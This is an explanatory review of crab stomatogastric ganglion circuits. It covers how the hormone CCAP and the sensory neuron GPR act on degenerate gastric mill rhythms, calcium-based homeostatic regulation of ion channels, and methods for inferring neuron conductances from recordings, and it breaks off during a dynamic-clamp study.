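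A 2026 model removes the exceptions in another way. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* describes a simulated controller for a four-legged gait, built from model STG neurons whose conductances varied up to fivefold. For each neuron, the controller computes three quantities that summarize how strongly its channels amplify or oppose voltage changes on fast, slow and very slow timescales. It then adjusts some of the neuron's maximal conductances until these quantities reach target values, instead of giving every neuron the same dose.

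Suppose two neurons have values of 2 and 4, and both need to reach 5. A fixed modulator that adds 2 leaves them at 4 and 6, so both miss. A controller that measures each gap adds 3 to the first and 1 to the second, so both reach 5. In the simulations, all 200 variable networks switched from a gallop to a trot without any change in their wiring. Grashow's serotonin experiments had no such feedback, which may be why serotonin sometimes failed.

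But the controller calculates its three quantities from the neuron's own conductances, which physiologists don't know in a living ganglion. A real neuron would need some internal signal to stand in for those quantities. The model is good evidence that modulation with feedback can work despite variation between neurons, but not that crabs modulate their circuits this way.

### One hormone, one current, two outcomes

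The clearest experiment on circuits that look alike comes from the gastric mill. Stimulating the projection neuron MCN1 or bathing the ganglion in the peptide CabPK starts a gastric mill rhythm. The two rhythms are nearly the same: the LG neuron bursts as the side teeth close, and interneuron 1 (Int1) fires as they open. Powell, Marder and Nusbaum (2021) disturbed both rhythms with the hormone CCAP and with the sensory neuron GPR, which responds to stretch in the stomach muscles.

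The rhythms differ in what makes LG burst. Rodriguez (2014), in *Distinct Circuit States Enable State-dependent Flexibility in a Rhythm Generating Network*, worked out much of the mechanism in Nusbaum's laboratory:

- **With MCN1**, the slow excitation that builds up in LG and then fades is the modulator-activated inward current.
- **With CabPK**, the peptide is present all the time. It activates the same current, which only brings LG close to firing, and also a second, slow inward current. The second current becomes available while Int1 holds LG's voltage down, produces a rebound burst and then shuts itself off.

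To check that the CabPK rhythm needs both currents, Rodriguez used dynamic clamp to cancel them one at a time with an equal and opposite artificial current. LG stopped bursting in each case. The researchers therefore knew that the mechanisms differed before they compared the responses.

CCAP activates the modulator-activated current in LG during both rhythms. It lengthens the closing phase and slows the rhythm in the MCN1 version, but shortens the opening phase and speeds up the rhythm in the CabPK version. In Rodriguez's early experiments on four preparations with the CabPK rhythm, CCAP shortened the opening phase from 11.4 to 8.1 seconds, while the closing phase stayed at about 5 seconds.

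The two mechanisms probably explain the difference. The MCN1 burst ends when the modulator-activated current fades, so the extra current from the hormone CCAP keeps LG firing longer. The CabPK burst ends when the second current shuts off, which CCAP does not prevent. Between bursts, though, the extra current brings LG closer to firing, so the next rebound comes sooner. In Rodriguez's computer model, adding the current to LG shortened the opening phase, as CCAP did, whereas adding it to Int1 lengthened that phase. Paclet and Duprat report that Powell and colleagues then used dynamic clamp to confirm that LG was the target, which rules out the simpler explanation that CCAP acted on different currents in the two rhythms.

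The circuits also differ in their sensitivity to CCAP. In Rodriguez's experiments, the CabPK rhythm responded only to concentrations of about 10⁻⁷ molar or more, roughly a thousand times the concentration that affects the MCN1 rhythm. At 10⁻⁸ molar, seven preparations with the CabPK rhythm showed no consistent change. A researcher who tested only that dose would have concluded that CCAP affects only the MCN1 rhythm, and would have missed that it can push the two rhythms in opposite directions.

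### The same response by different routes

In both rhythms, the opening phase became longer when the GPR neuron fired during it. In six of Rodriguez's preparations with the CabPK rhythm, the opening phase grew from 11.6 to 31.4 seconds on average and the closing phase did not change.

GPR must act by a different route in the CabPK rhythm, because in the MCN1 rhythm it works by reducing MCN1's release of peptide, and MCN1 plays no part in the CabPK rhythm. GPR also inhibits LG, both directly and by exciting DG and Int1, which inhibit LG. Rodriguez tested which of these connections matters. Silencing DG did not abolish GPR's effect. Making Int1 fire faster lengthened the opening phase only slightly in two preparations, from 5.7 to 6.8 seconds and from 16.4 to 19.5. A puff of serotonin, one of GPR's transmitters, lengthened it from 4.2 to 69.5 seconds in one preparation and from 3.6 to 25 in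 another. Serotonin inhibits LG and has no direct effect on Int1, so GPR probably acts on LG directly, though the evidence comes from very few preparations.

| | MCN1 rhythm | CabPK rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Main current behind LG's burst | Modulator-activated inward current | A second, slow inward current |
| Effect of CCAP | Longer closing phase, slower rhythm | Shorter opening phase, faster rhythm |
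| Effect of GPR during the opening phase | Longer opening phase | Longer opening phase |
| Probable route of GPR's effect | Less peptide release from MCN1 | Direct inhibition of LG |

*Degenerate circuits use distinct mechanisms to respond similarly to the same perturbation*, an earlier version of the study by Powell and colleagues, stresses that this limits research on less accessible circuits. Someone who tested only GPR would have had good reason to think that the two rhythms shared a mechanism.

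Even GPR might distinguish the two rhythms if it fired at another point in the cycle. It has no effect during the closing phase of the MCN1 rhythm, but in Rodriguez's model of the CabPK rhythm, the same input during the closing phase shortened LG's burst from 2.7 to about 1.5 seconds. If this prediction holds in the living ganglion, the two circuits respond alike to GPR in one part of the cycle but not in another.

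These experiments concern two states that a single ganglion can produce at different times with the same wiring diagram. They do not show that two crabs with the same modulators would respond differently to CCAP. The crashes at high temperature are more relevant to that question, though their causes are less clear.

### What "the same" can mean

Paclet and Duprat argue from the gastric mill results that degeneracy is a relation between a system, an output and a perturbation. The two circuits are degenerate when tested with the hormone and redundant when tested with the sensory neuron, although the circuits and their resting output are unchanged between tests. They compare degeneracy to solubility, which depends on both the substance and the liquid, since salt dissolves in water but not in every liquid.

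The experiments support most of this. The choice of output matters because heat changes the pyloric period fourfold but hardly changes the phases, so the circuit is stable when measured by phase and unstable when measured by period. The perturbation's dose and timing also need to be specified, as CCAP and GPR show. The boundary of the system matters too. MCN1 is not an STG neuron, but its release of peptide in the ganglion helps time the rhythm, so an account limited to the STG's own neurons would omit part of the mechanism that distinguishes the two states.

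It would be clearer to say that the circuits' responses to GPR matched than to call the circuits "redundant" with respect to GPR. Redundant parts are interchangeable, but these circuits respond to GPR through different synapses. A drug that blocked GPR's effect on MCN1 would probably abolish the response in one rhythm and spare it in the other. Matching responses are also weaker evidence than differing ones. A single well-controlled difference shows that two circuits work differently, whatever later tests find, while circuits that have matched in every test so far may still differ in the next.

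The disagreement is partly about what "degenerate" means, since both sides accept that the circuits have similar outputs, different mechanisms and different responses to the hormone CCAP. Rodriguez thought that opposite responses to CCAP would count against calling the two rhythms degenerate, and suggested that degeneracy might be an artifact of testing too few inputs. Paclet and Duprat hold that such a divergence establishes degeneracy.

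Paclet and Duprat also want to measure degeneracy, using formulas that Giulio Tononi and colleagues proposed in 1999. The researcher injects noise into some of a circuit's n elements and calculates how much information the output then carries about them. Write I(X) for the information from the whole circuit and I(xᵢ) for that from element i. Redundancy and degeneracy are then

R = Σᵢ I(xᵢ) − I(X)

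D = Σₖ [Īₖ − (k/n) · I(X)]

where Īₖ is the average information from all groups of k elements. R is high when single elements already carry much of what the whole circuit carries. D is meant to be high when elements overlap in their effects and yet remain distinct.

For a circuit of two elements, however, D is always half of R. The term for k = 2 is zero, and the term for k = 1 is half the sum of the two single values minus half of I(X). Two identical cells with overlapping effects would therefore get a positive score for degeneracy, although they are the textbook case of redundancy. In larger circuits, D also depends on subsets of intermediate size, but a high score alone would still not prove that the elements are different. The formula also does not compare two alternative circuits, such as the MCN1 and CabPK versions of the gastric mill. The perturbation test remains better evidence of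 degeneracy than a high score.

Saying that two circuits "do the same thing" is therefore incomplete without stating what the researcher measured and under which conditions. For the pyloric circuits of different crabs, a defensible claim is that PD, LP and PY keep nearly the same phases between 7 and 23 °C while modulatory input is intact. That may be all a crab needs, since it seldom encounters water much warmer than 23 °C. Predicting how an individual ganglion will respond to an untested drug requires more information, because circuits that match under these conditions may respond differently to the drug.

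## How neurons regulate their own ion channels

A neuron in the stomatogastric ganglion (STG) lasts for years, but it replaces its ion channels over hours, days or weeks. It also grows severalfold between the juvenile and the adult animal, while its firing pattern stays much the same. A fixed number of each type of channel would not keep such a cell working. Bauer and colleagues note that, according to models, a neuron must use its electrical activity to adjust its channel numbers if even its general type of behavior is to stay stable. The same feedback could explain how crabs develop different sets of conductances that all work, without genes that specify each value.

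### The feedback loop

Calcium probably carries the signal. A neuron's calcium channels open when its voltage rises, so the average calcium concentration inside the cell is a rough measure of how active the cell has been. The proposed loop has four steps:

1. A change in activity changes the average calcium concentration.
2. Calcium moves away from a target level.
3. Calcium-sensitive enzymes and gene-regulating proteins change the production of mRNA for ion channels.
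4. The cell gains or loses channels, which shifts its conductances until its activity brings calcium back to the target.

This slow adjustment is called homeostatic regulation. In 1994 Gina Turrigiano, Larry Abbott and Marder reported evidence for it in lobster STG neurons isolated in culture. The neurons fired continuously at first, but over several days their conductances changed and they began to burst. Rhythmic stimulation returned bursting neurons to continuous firing, and this effect depended on calcium.

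### Models that tune themselves

In 1993 Gwendal LeMasson, Marder and Abbott published a model neuron that used calcium to adjust its own maximal conductances. It could start from a range of conductances, but it always settled on the same final set, so it could not explain why conductances differ between animals.

In 1998, Zheng Liu, Marder and colleagues built a model with three calcium sensors instead of one. One sensor responded to the brief calcium signals that spikes cause, one to the slow wave beneath a burst, and one to the average calcium signal. The model reached similar bursting patterns with different conductances. O'Leary, Williams and colleagues later ran it from 9,370 random starting points in *Correlations in ion channel expression emerge from homeostatic tuning rules* (2013), and 86% of the runs met the targets for all three sensors.

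The 2013 study also explained how correlations between channels could arise. Its simplest model had three voltage-independent conductances, each of which changed at its own rate when calcium was off target. On a three-dimensional graph of the conductances, all the combinations that give the target calcium level form a plane. The rates determine the direction in which a cell moves toward the plane, and its starting point helps determine where it lands. Cells that start at different points therefore end with different conductances, but the rates shape how those conductances are correlated across cells.

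The rates did not need fine tuning. When O'Leary and colleagues chose the rates and directions of regulation at random, 62% of the simple models still reached a stable target. A model could regulate one conductance in the "wrong" direction, as long as the others compensated.

To check whether the pattern came from regulation, the team generated two million bursting-neuron models with random conductances and no feedback. They kept the 8,638 that came close to the same calcium targets, and the conductances of these models showed much less structure. This helps explain why the model LP neurons of Taylor, Goaillard and Marder, which had no feedback, lacked the strong correlations found in crabs.

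### Why a shared error signal fixes the ratios

In 2014 O'Leary, Williams and colleagues, in *Cell types, network homeostasis and pathological compensation*, reduced the rule to two equations for each type of channel *i*:

τᵢ · dmᵢ/dt = Ca_target − Ca

τ_g · dgᵢ/dt = mᵢ − gᵢ

Here mᵢ is the amount of mRNA for the channel and gᵢ is its maximal conductance, both in scaled units. Ca is the calcium concentration, and the difference on the right of the first equation is the error. The smaller the time constant τᵢ, the faster a given error changes the mRNA. In the second equation, the conductance follows the mRNA with a delay set by τ_g.

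The mRNA adds up the error over time, which engineers call integral control. If the cell starts with almost no channels, each conductance ends up at

gᵢ ≈ (1/τᵢ) × (accumulated error)

The accumulated error is the same for every channel in the cell, so it cancels when one conductance is divided by another:

gᵢ / gⱼ ≈ τⱼ / τᵢ

Suppose channel A has a time constant of 2 and channel B has one of 10, in arbitrary units. If calcium stays 1 unit below the target for 100 hours and then reaches it, the accumulated error is 100. A ends at 100/2 = 50 and B at 100/10 = 10. A second neuron leaks more current and needs an accumulated error of 160 to become active enough. If a disturbance later silences that neuron, it may need 20 more units of accumulated error.

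| Neuron | Accumulated error | Channel A | Channel B | A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Second, with more leak | 160 | 80 | 16 | 5 |
| Second, after a disturbance | 180 | 90 | 18 | 5 |

On a graph of A against B, all three points lie on a straight line through the origin. The match is only approximate if the cell starts with some channels. If the first neuron started with 5 units of each, it would end with 55 and 15, a ratio of 3.7.

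Changing the time constants changes the conductance ratios and therefore the type of neuron. O'Leary and colleagues used the same seven voltage-dependent channels to build five types of model neuron, including ones that fired steadily, fired in bursts, or rebounded after inhibition. In one bursting type, 20 neurons with random starting points and leak conductances ended with conductances that varied severalfold but were correlated across the neurons.

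The 2014 model also gives the target a possible physical basis. It assumes that calcium slows the production of a regulator molecule, which the cell breaks down at a constant rate. The amount of regulator stays constant only at the one calcium level where production equals breakdown. The two rates therefore determine the target, and the cell does not have to store it anywhere.

If each channel had its own regulator, even a slight difference between the regulators' calcium targets would cause problems. Suppose one regulator's target is 4 micromolar and another's is 5. If calcium settles at 4, it stays below the second regulator's target, so that regulator keeps adding channels without limit. O'Leary and colleagues therefore argue that a neuron probably needs a single "master regulator" for all the channels it controls in this way.

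That conclusion applies to regulators that accumulate the same calcium error. Yang and colleagues combined models with dynamic-clamp experiments and found evidence for several feedback loops working in parallel. Such loops can coexist if they track different features of activity and the cell has enough kinds of channel to meet all their targets. The three-sensor models work this way, although the version in *Relative timescale of channel voltage dependence and channel density regulation* (Mondal, Calabrese and Marder, 2025) also limits how large the conductances can grow and slows regulation once the sensors are close enough to their targets.

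### Assembling a circuit and keeping it as it grows

O'Leary and colleagues next let a model three-cell pyloric circuit regulate both its channels and its synapses. Of 507 runs from random starting values, 99.6% produced a stable rhythm in which the cells fired in the order PD, LP, PY. They then added a leak that silenced the pacemaker. This stopped nearly all the rhythms, but 93.5% recovered with the leak still present. Conductances changed in all three cells, although only one had the leak. A circuit can therefore recover its rhythm even when each cell senses only its own calcium.

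The high success rate depended on suitable time constants. The team started with a circuit they had tuned by hand, converted its conductances into time constants, adjusted those by hand too, and then searched nearby values for sets that worked reliably. The model shows that one rule can produce many working circuits, but it doesn't explain how evolution found suitable time constants.

This rule handles growth better than any other disturbance. A neuron with twice the membrane area needs twice as many channels of every type to keep the same voltage behavior. The rule already changes all the conductances in proportion, so the cell does not need to measure its own size. Gorur-Shandilya, Marder and O'Leary (2020), in *Activity-dependent compensation of cell size is vulnerable to targeted deletion*, tested 635 bursting neuron models. After a change in size, the burst period and duty cycle were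 within 20% of their original values at about 80% of the stable points that regulation could reach.

### Recovery after decentralization

Cutting off the ganglion's modulatory input slows or stops the pyloric rhythm, so researchers can test whether the neurons readjust. *Episodic bouts of activity accompany recovery of rhythmic output* (2003) followed crab ganglia for days after this operation. Several hours after the input was lost, the rhythm began to return in bouts of 40 to 900 seconds, separated by gaps of 20 seconds to 13 hours. The rhythm became stable after one to four days.

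*Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness* reports a similar recovery in six crab preparations. In its one detailed example, the phases returned to at least 90% of their original values within 24 hours, but the frequency reached only about 75%. Hamood and colleagues, however, saw no recovery in the same species. Deterioration in the dish probably doesn't explain their result, because their intact preparations kept nearly normal frequencies for five or six days. The cause of the disagreement is unknown.

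In lobsters, the rhythm returned after three to four days in culture, although it was slower than before. The chemical synapses had weakened by up to half, so stronger synapses could not explain the recovery. The main change was in the neurons' voltage-dependent properties. Thoby-Brisson and Simmers (2000), in *Transition to Endogenous Bursting After Long-Term Decentralization Requires De Novo Transcription*, found that recovery required the neurons to make new RNA during a critical period, as one would expect if they were changing their channels.

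These results support slow regulation of channels, but not specifically the calcium rule. *Activity and neuromodulatory input contribute to the recovery* describes experiments that altered either the circuit's activity or its modulators before decentralization, and both changes affected the recovery. Modulators may therefore act on channel production directly as well as through activity, which would fit the 2007 finding that they coordinate a neuron's currents. A single slow feedback loop also does not obviously predict the irregular bouts.

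The partial recovery of frequency is compatible with the rule, because a neuron that regulates its average calcium could return exactly to its target while its frequency stayed low. Tang, Hudson and Prinz (2012), in *Reducing the maximal calcium conductance in models of the pyloric network*, found that model circuits failed to recover if their calcium conductance dropped after decentralization. Nobody has shown that such a drop explains why some real ganglia do not recover.

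### Changing one channel at a time

A more specific test is to change one channel and see whether the others change. In 2003 Jason MacLean, Harris-Warrick and colleagues injected lobster PD neurons with RNA for the channel that carries the A-current. The A-current grew substantially, but the neurons' firing hardly changed because the h-current, which has the opposite effect on rebound, also grew.

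In a control experiment, the researchers injected RNA for a mutant version of the channel that carried no current, and the h-current still increased. The mutant channel could not have altered the neuron's activity by passing current, so the increase was not activity-dependent compensation. Some link between the two channels must bypass the calcium loop.

The link seems to work in only one direction. When the same laboratory increased the h-current instead, the A-current did not rise, and the neurons' firing changed. So a correlation between these two currents across animals could come from a direct link in how the cell makes the channels, from a shared calcium signal, or from both.

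### When compensation makes things worse

O'Leary and colleagues removed one channel type at a time from their 2014 models and let regulation continue. Calcium returned to its target in every case, but the original firing pattern did not always return.

| Original firing | Channel removed | Immediate effect | After regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursting | h-current | Silence | Bursting |
| Bursting | Slow calcium current | Faster bursting in one cell, silence in another | Bursting in both |
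| Bursting | Transient calcium current | Silence | Continuous firing |
| Continuous | Slow calcium current | Slight change in firing rate | Firing rate restored |
| Continuous | Transient calcium current | Faster firing | Silence |

In the last case, the cell kept firing until regulation silenced it. Regulation can fail this way because different firing patterns can have the same average calcium. In an invented example, a neuron whose calcium is at 10 for 40% of each cycle and at zero for the rest has the same average as one whose calcium stays at 4. A sensor that measures only the average responds the same way to both. Removing a calcium channel is especially risky because it changes the relationship between firing and calcium that the rule depends on.

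Even a silent neuron can satisfy the rule. Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues found model neurons that settled at a steady voltage where some calcium channels stayed partly open. Enough calcium entered through them to meet the target, so regulation stopped. This happened only in models with a high density of calcium channels.

They also found changes in channel numbers that had almost no immediate effect but led to the wrong firing pattern after regulation. An experimenter who removes a channel and records days later therefore sees the effect of the removal combined with the cell's response to it. Recording within minutes might give the opposite impression of what the channel does.

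Normal neuromodulation can conflict with a neuron's regulation of its own calcium. Fyon and Drion (2026), in *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate*, simulated 200 STG neurons with different conductances and changed two conductances in each to switch it from continuous firing to bursting. This moved calcium away from its target, and calcium regulation adjusted the conductances in response. Some neurons kept bursting, some stopped, and others reached unrealistic conductances. When modulation also used feedback to maintain bursting, all the neurons kept bursting and reached the calcium target. This works only if some combination of conductances produces both the desired firing and the target calcium level, which is not always the case.

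### Two sources of correlation

The shared-error rule with positive time constants makes every pair of conductances rise and fall together, but some pairs of measured currents have weak or even negative correlations. *Dimensionality reduction of neuronal degeneracy reveals two interfering physiological mechanisms* (Fyon, Franci and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on models of an STG neuron and a dopamine-releasing neuron.

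The researchers chose 200 versions of each neuron that fired similarly but had different conductances. The largest pattern of variation accounted for about 40% of the total and was close to a proportional scaling of all the conductances, as the regulation rule would produce. Much of the remaining variation came from neurons that used different ratios of channels to get the same electrical behavior.

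Fyon and colleagues then varied scale and ratios separately in new sets of model neurons. Varying only the scale made all the correlations positive. Varying only the ratios made the correlation positive when two channels had opposite effects on the voltage at the same timescale. It was negative when their effects were similar, because a cell with more of one channel needs less of the other.

When both kinds of variation are present, they can hide each other. Suppose two channels can replace one another, and a small neuron needs a total of 10 units while a large one needs 15. One small neuron has 4 units of the first channel and 6 of the second, and another has 6 and 4. One large neuron has 6 and 9, and another has 9 and 6. Among neurons of the same size, the one with more of the first channel has less of the second, but the correlation across all four neurons is −0.02, so a physiologist could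 easily conclude that the channels are unrelated.

The size of a correlation can also depend on the neuron's state. In the dopamine-neuron model, the correlation between two calcium conductances was −0.45 during continuous firing and 0.03 during strong bursting. Channel correlations are therefore weak evidence about a regulation rule unless researchers also know the cells' sizes and modulatory states. The 2014 rule can account for the scaling, but with one fixed set of time constants it does not explain why the ratios would differ much between animals.

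### Is the rule simpler than the parameters?

O'Leary and colleagues suggest that a simple feedback rule makes it fairly easy to find a working circuit in a complicated space of parameters. The rule does not reduce the number of unknowns in a single neuron, because a model cell with seven regulated conductances needs seven time constants and a target. But the same eight numbers can be used for every animal and to predict how a cell will respond to growth or a disturbance. Real channels do not follow the rule exactly. If they did, measuring one conductance would reveal the other six, but many pairs of channels in the crab's heart ganglion are uncorrelated.

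The rule may also change as a neuron matures. Positive time constants make all the conductances grow together, which suits a developing neuron, but mature neurons can raise some conductances while lowering others. In one model of a bursting neuron, adding a leak left the burst period 47% longer after regulation. O'Leary and colleagues searched 38,400 sets of time constants and found one that kept the period within 5% of normal, with three of the seven channels regulated in the opposite direction. The neuron could not have developed using that set, so it would need one rule for development and another for maintenance.

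Predicting how a neuron will respond may require knowing its history as well as the rule it uses to regulate its channels. PD neurons that have already been exposed to high potassium resume bursting faster the next time, although their normal activity looks unchanged. Mondal, Calabrese and Marder (2026), in *Persistent adaptation through dual-timescale regulation of ion channel properties*, reproduced this in a model where channel numbers change slowly and the channels' voltage dependence changes quickly. Of 20 model neurons exposed to high potassium three times, 19 took longest to recover the first time.

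To find out whether the first exposure had its lasting effect through the neurons' channel numbers or through the channels' voltage dependence, the researchers reset one and left the other unchanged. Neurons that kept their new channel numbers recovered almost at once. Of the 20 that kept only the new voltage dependence, 18 were slow to recover again. Two crabs with the same genes and the same regulatory rule could therefore have different conductances because only one had been exposed to a disturbance.

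### What researchers have not measured

The models specify what a sensor must do, but nobody has identified the complete pathway in an STG neuron. The master regulator could be a protein that controls genes or an enzyme that acts on such proteins. Calcium concentration can differ between the membrane, the cell body and the nucleus, and researchers do not know which matters for each step. Mondal and colleagues adjusted the targets in their 2025 model by trial and error until the model neuron burst reliably. A real neuron might tolerate a range of activity rather than correct every departure from a single value.

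No one has measured the time constants either. The 2014 model predicts that if two channels are correlated across animals, the slope of the line relating them equals the ratio of their production rates. Researchers could test this in LP neurons on *shaw* and *shab*, two potassium-channel genes whose mRNA levels are correlated. They would need to measure how fast a single neuron makes each mRNA. Existing counts show only the amount present when the cell was removed.

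Another test would be to disturb a neuron mildly and track its calcium for days to see whether the average returns exactly to its earlier value. Integral control predicts that it will, even if the firing pattern does not. A lasting difference would be evidence against integral control, provided the cell has enough channels to correct the disturbance.

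## Working back from recordings to a circuit's parameters

Measuring every conductance in one crab is impractical, but recording its rhythm is routine, so researchers have tried to calculate the conductances from the recording. They call this the inverse problem because a conductance-based model calculates voltages from conductances.

A method for inferring a circuit's parameters from recordings might predict the circuit's activity, recover currents that nobody measured, or identify the circuit's actual set of conductances. Good predictions of activity are weak evidence that the method has recovered the unmeasured currents or identified the actual conductances.

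### What a voltage recording can determine

If a cell's capacitance is known, the rate at which its voltage changes gives the total current through its membrane. A cell with a capacitance of 1 nanofarad whose voltage rises by 5 millivolts per millisecond has a total current of −5 nanoamperes. Many combinations of currents add up to −5 nanoamperes. The table shows two, using the reversal potentials from the earlier example (−80 millivolts for potassium and +30 millivolts for sodium) and assuming that the same conductances are open at both voltages.

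| Open potassium conductance | Open sodium conductance | At −50 mV | At −20 mV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 µS | 0.1 µS | Rises 5 mV per ms | Falls 1 mV per ms |
| 0.2 µS | 0.1375 µS | Rises 5 mV per ms | Falls 5.1 mV per ms |

The two cells are indistinguishable at −50 millivolts but differ clearly at −20. A voltage trace that covers a wide range can therefore separate some currents that a measurement at a single moment cannot. This approach works poorly for two channel types that have the same reversal potential and open at about the same time, because their currents rise and fall together throughout the recording.

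Even a perfect separation gives only the conductance of the channels that are open. To get the maximal conductance, the researcher divides by the fraction of channels open, which comes from the model. If the open conductance is 0.1 microsiemens and the model puts the fraction at one half, the estimate is 0.2 microsiemens. If the true fraction is one quarter, the true value is 0.4. A model that doubles the open fraction at every voltage will fit the recording perfectly and still give half the true maximal conductance.

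*Efficient fitting of conductance-based model neurons from somatic current clamp* describes this kind of compensation in simulated neurons of the thalamus and cortex. Some deliberate errors in the assumptions hardly worsened the fit, because the fitted maximal conductances changed to compensate for them. Such a fit can still be used to reproduce the voltage, but its quality does not show whether the conductances are correct.

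The problem is much easier when only one part of the cell is unknown. In *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs*, Beck, Deistler and colleagues (2026) simulated a neuron with sodium, potassium and leak channels, then replaced the potassium channel with a small artificial neural network. They fitted the network to a single voltage trace to recover the value the channel's gate moves toward at each voltage and how fast it gets there. The recovered curves were close to the true ones at voltages the neuron often reached, and less accurate at very high and very low voltages.

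Without noise or other errors, 85% of 20 runs converged on a solution. The share fell to 40% at the highest of three noise levels, and to 50% when the cell's other parameters were furthest from their true values. A living STG neuron is a harder case because the researcher knows none of its parameters exactly.

### A probability for every set of conductances

If many sets of conductances fit a recording, a method that returns only the best one is misleading. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2020) instead estimates how probable each possible set is, given the recording. The paper applies this method to a three-cell pyloric model with 31 unknown conductances, eight for the channels of each cell and seven for the synapses.

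The method takes a simulator, an allowed range for each parameter and the recorded data. Its output follows Bayes' rule:

p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) · p(θ)

Here θ is a set of parameters and x the data. The prior, p(θ), describes what the researcher considers plausible beforehand. The likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability that a circuit with those parameters would produce those data. The result, p(θ | x), is the posterior. For a noisy simulation summarized by features such as burst length, nobody can calculate the likelihood in practice, so Gonçalves and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the posterior directly:

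1. They drew parameters at random from the allowed ranges and simulated each circuit.
2. They reduced each simulation to a list of features.
3. They trained the network to turn a list of features into a probability distribution over parameters. The penalty for each simulation was −log q, where q is the probability density that the network had assigned to the parameters really used.
4. They gave the trained network the features of a real recording.

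This penalty discourages the network from settling on one answer when there are several. If two parameter sets produce the same features equally often, a network that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), compared with 1.20 for one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

The real recording came from the nerves of a decentralized Jonah crab ganglion at 11 °C. Gonçalves and colleagues simulated 18.5 million circuits for 10 seconds each. All three cells burst in 174,000 of them, just under 1%, and the team used these as training data. A grid with five values for each parameter would have needed about 4.7 × 10²¹ simulations.

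Of the 18 features used to describe each rhythm, 15 come from the 2004 search of 20 million circuits. These 15 follow almost entirely from six times: the period, the lengths of the three bursts and the two delays between the starts of successive bursts. The duty cycles, gaps and phases are sums, differences or ratios of these times. The remaining three features only exclude circuits in which a cell's voltage stays high for too long. Six numbers cannot normally determine 31 unknowns, so about 25 independent combinations of conductances would remain undetermined even if the recording had no noise.

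Gonçalves and colleagues found that many conductances could take almost any value in their allowed ranges, so the limits on those conductances come largely from the ranges the researchers chose and not from the crab recordings. But the values had to suit one another. When the researchers picked each conductance independently from its own estimated distribution, the resulting circuits rarely produced a pyloric rhythm.

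The team chose two circuits with very different conductances whose rhythms both closely matched the recording, and found a continuous path between them along which the rhythm hardly changed. In principle, a ganglion could move gradually from one set of conductances to the other without losing its rhythm, which would make slow regulation of its channels much safer. However, the team reported this path for only one pair of circuits, and they acknowledge that isolated "islands" of other solutions are hard to rule out.

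Moving the parameters from a point on the path in the direction that lowered their probability fastest destroyed the pyloric rhythm, even though the move was only 1/27 as long as the path.

Across all the plausible circuits, most pairs of conductances were only weakly correlated. Gonçalves and colleagues then held 29 of the 31 conductances fixed in each of 500 circuits. The remaining two had to lie in a narrow range and were often strongly correlated. The two findings are compatible because, when the other conductances can vary, they can compensate for changes in the pair. Suppose a cell works whenever three conductances, a, b and c, add up to 12. Then a and b can each be 2 or 4 in any combination, as long as c makes up the difference, so a and b are uncorrelated across the four possible cells. If c is fixed at 6, raising a requires lowering b.

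Most of the strongest of these correlations were between channels in the same neuron. In all three cells, more A-current went with more h-current, as it did when lobster PD neurons were injected with RNA. This match gives the model only limited support, because living cells seem to link the two channels even without the trade-off in the model. More h-current could also offset stronger synaptic input to a cell, which fits dynamic-clamp experiments on LP and PD.

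Gonçalves and colleagues tested the estimates by simulating parameter sets drawn from the posterior, and the resulting rhythms matched the recording well. This test could not check the estimated conductances themselves, because nobody had measured them in that ganglion. In a separate test on a simulated single neuron, the known true parameter values lay in the region of high probability. The stomatogastric circuit is near the method's limit, because estimating a full posterior becomes much harder above about 30 parameters.

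### Populations of neurons from spike times

Electrodes outside a cell usually detect its spikes but not the slower changes in its voltage. In *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times*, Brandoit, Ernst and colleagues (2025) start from spike times alone. Their method needs a model whose channel types and gating are already known, and it produces a population of model neurons that fire similarly but have different maximal conductances.

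The method estimates the conductances indirectly. A neural network first converts the spike times into a probability distribution over summary quantities called dynamic input conductances. These measure fast, slow and very slow feedback near the voltage where spikes begin, and are the same quantities that the simulated gait controller adjusted. Brandoit and colleagues trained the network on 1.2 million simulated neurons.

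The second step draws a target from that distribution and finds conductances that meet it. An algorithm sets some conductances at random and solves for the others. For example, if a summary quantity equalled 2a − b, where a and b are conductances, and its target were 6, then a random b of 2 would require an a of 4, and a b of 10 would require an a of 8. Repeating the draw produces as many different neurons as the researcher wants. In the STG model the relationship is not quite linear, so the algorithm recalculates it and solves again. After five rounds, the remaining error is about one-fifteenth of what it is after one, and the whole procedure takes milliseconds.

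For the main test, Brandoit and colleagues simulated four groups of 256 STG neurons. Two groups burst and two fired continuously. They used the method to produce new neurons from each original's spike times, then compared how the new and original neurons fired. The distributions of firing rate, burst length and spikes per burst matched closely. To check what the network had extracted from the spike times, they also had it classify neurons as bursting or firing continuously, and it was right 99.83% of the time. Its estimates of the number of spikes per burst were off by 0.16 on average.

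These figures don't measure how accurate the inferred conductances are. The team notes that the conductances still need to be compared with measurements from real neurons with similar firing patterns. Continuous firing is also more ambiguous than bursting, because different combinations of slow and very slow feedback can produce the same firing rate.

The method also does not yet include synapses, which limits its use on a circuit like the pyloric one. LP bursts in the working ganglion because the kernel inhibits it rhythmically. Given LP's spike times, the method would have to reproduce those bursts with LP's own channels, and could return hundreds of model neurons that match the recording but lack the inhibition that causes LP's bursting.

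### Two living neurons with known synapses

Checking an inferred current requires knowing the real one, which is rarely possible in an intact circuit. Measuring a synaptic current usually means holding the cell's voltage constant or blocking other currents, which disrupts the activity being studied. In *Quantitative prediction of intracellular dynamics and synaptic currents*, Burghi, Schapiro and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by building artificial synapses whose currents they knew.

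The researchers took two GM neurons in a crab's STG, cut off their modulatory input and blocked the glutamate synapses with picrotoxin. They then used dynamic clamp to join the two into a half-center oscillator, much as Grashow and colleagues had done. A computer calculated the synaptic currents before injecting them, so it could also save them, but the neurons still had their natural channels, whose properties were unknown.

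The team also injected a small, randomly varying current into each cell so that the voltages would not simply repeat the same cycle. They trained a model on about 165 seconds of the two voltages and these random currents, and tested it on 27 seconds held out from training. The training data did not include the synaptic currents.

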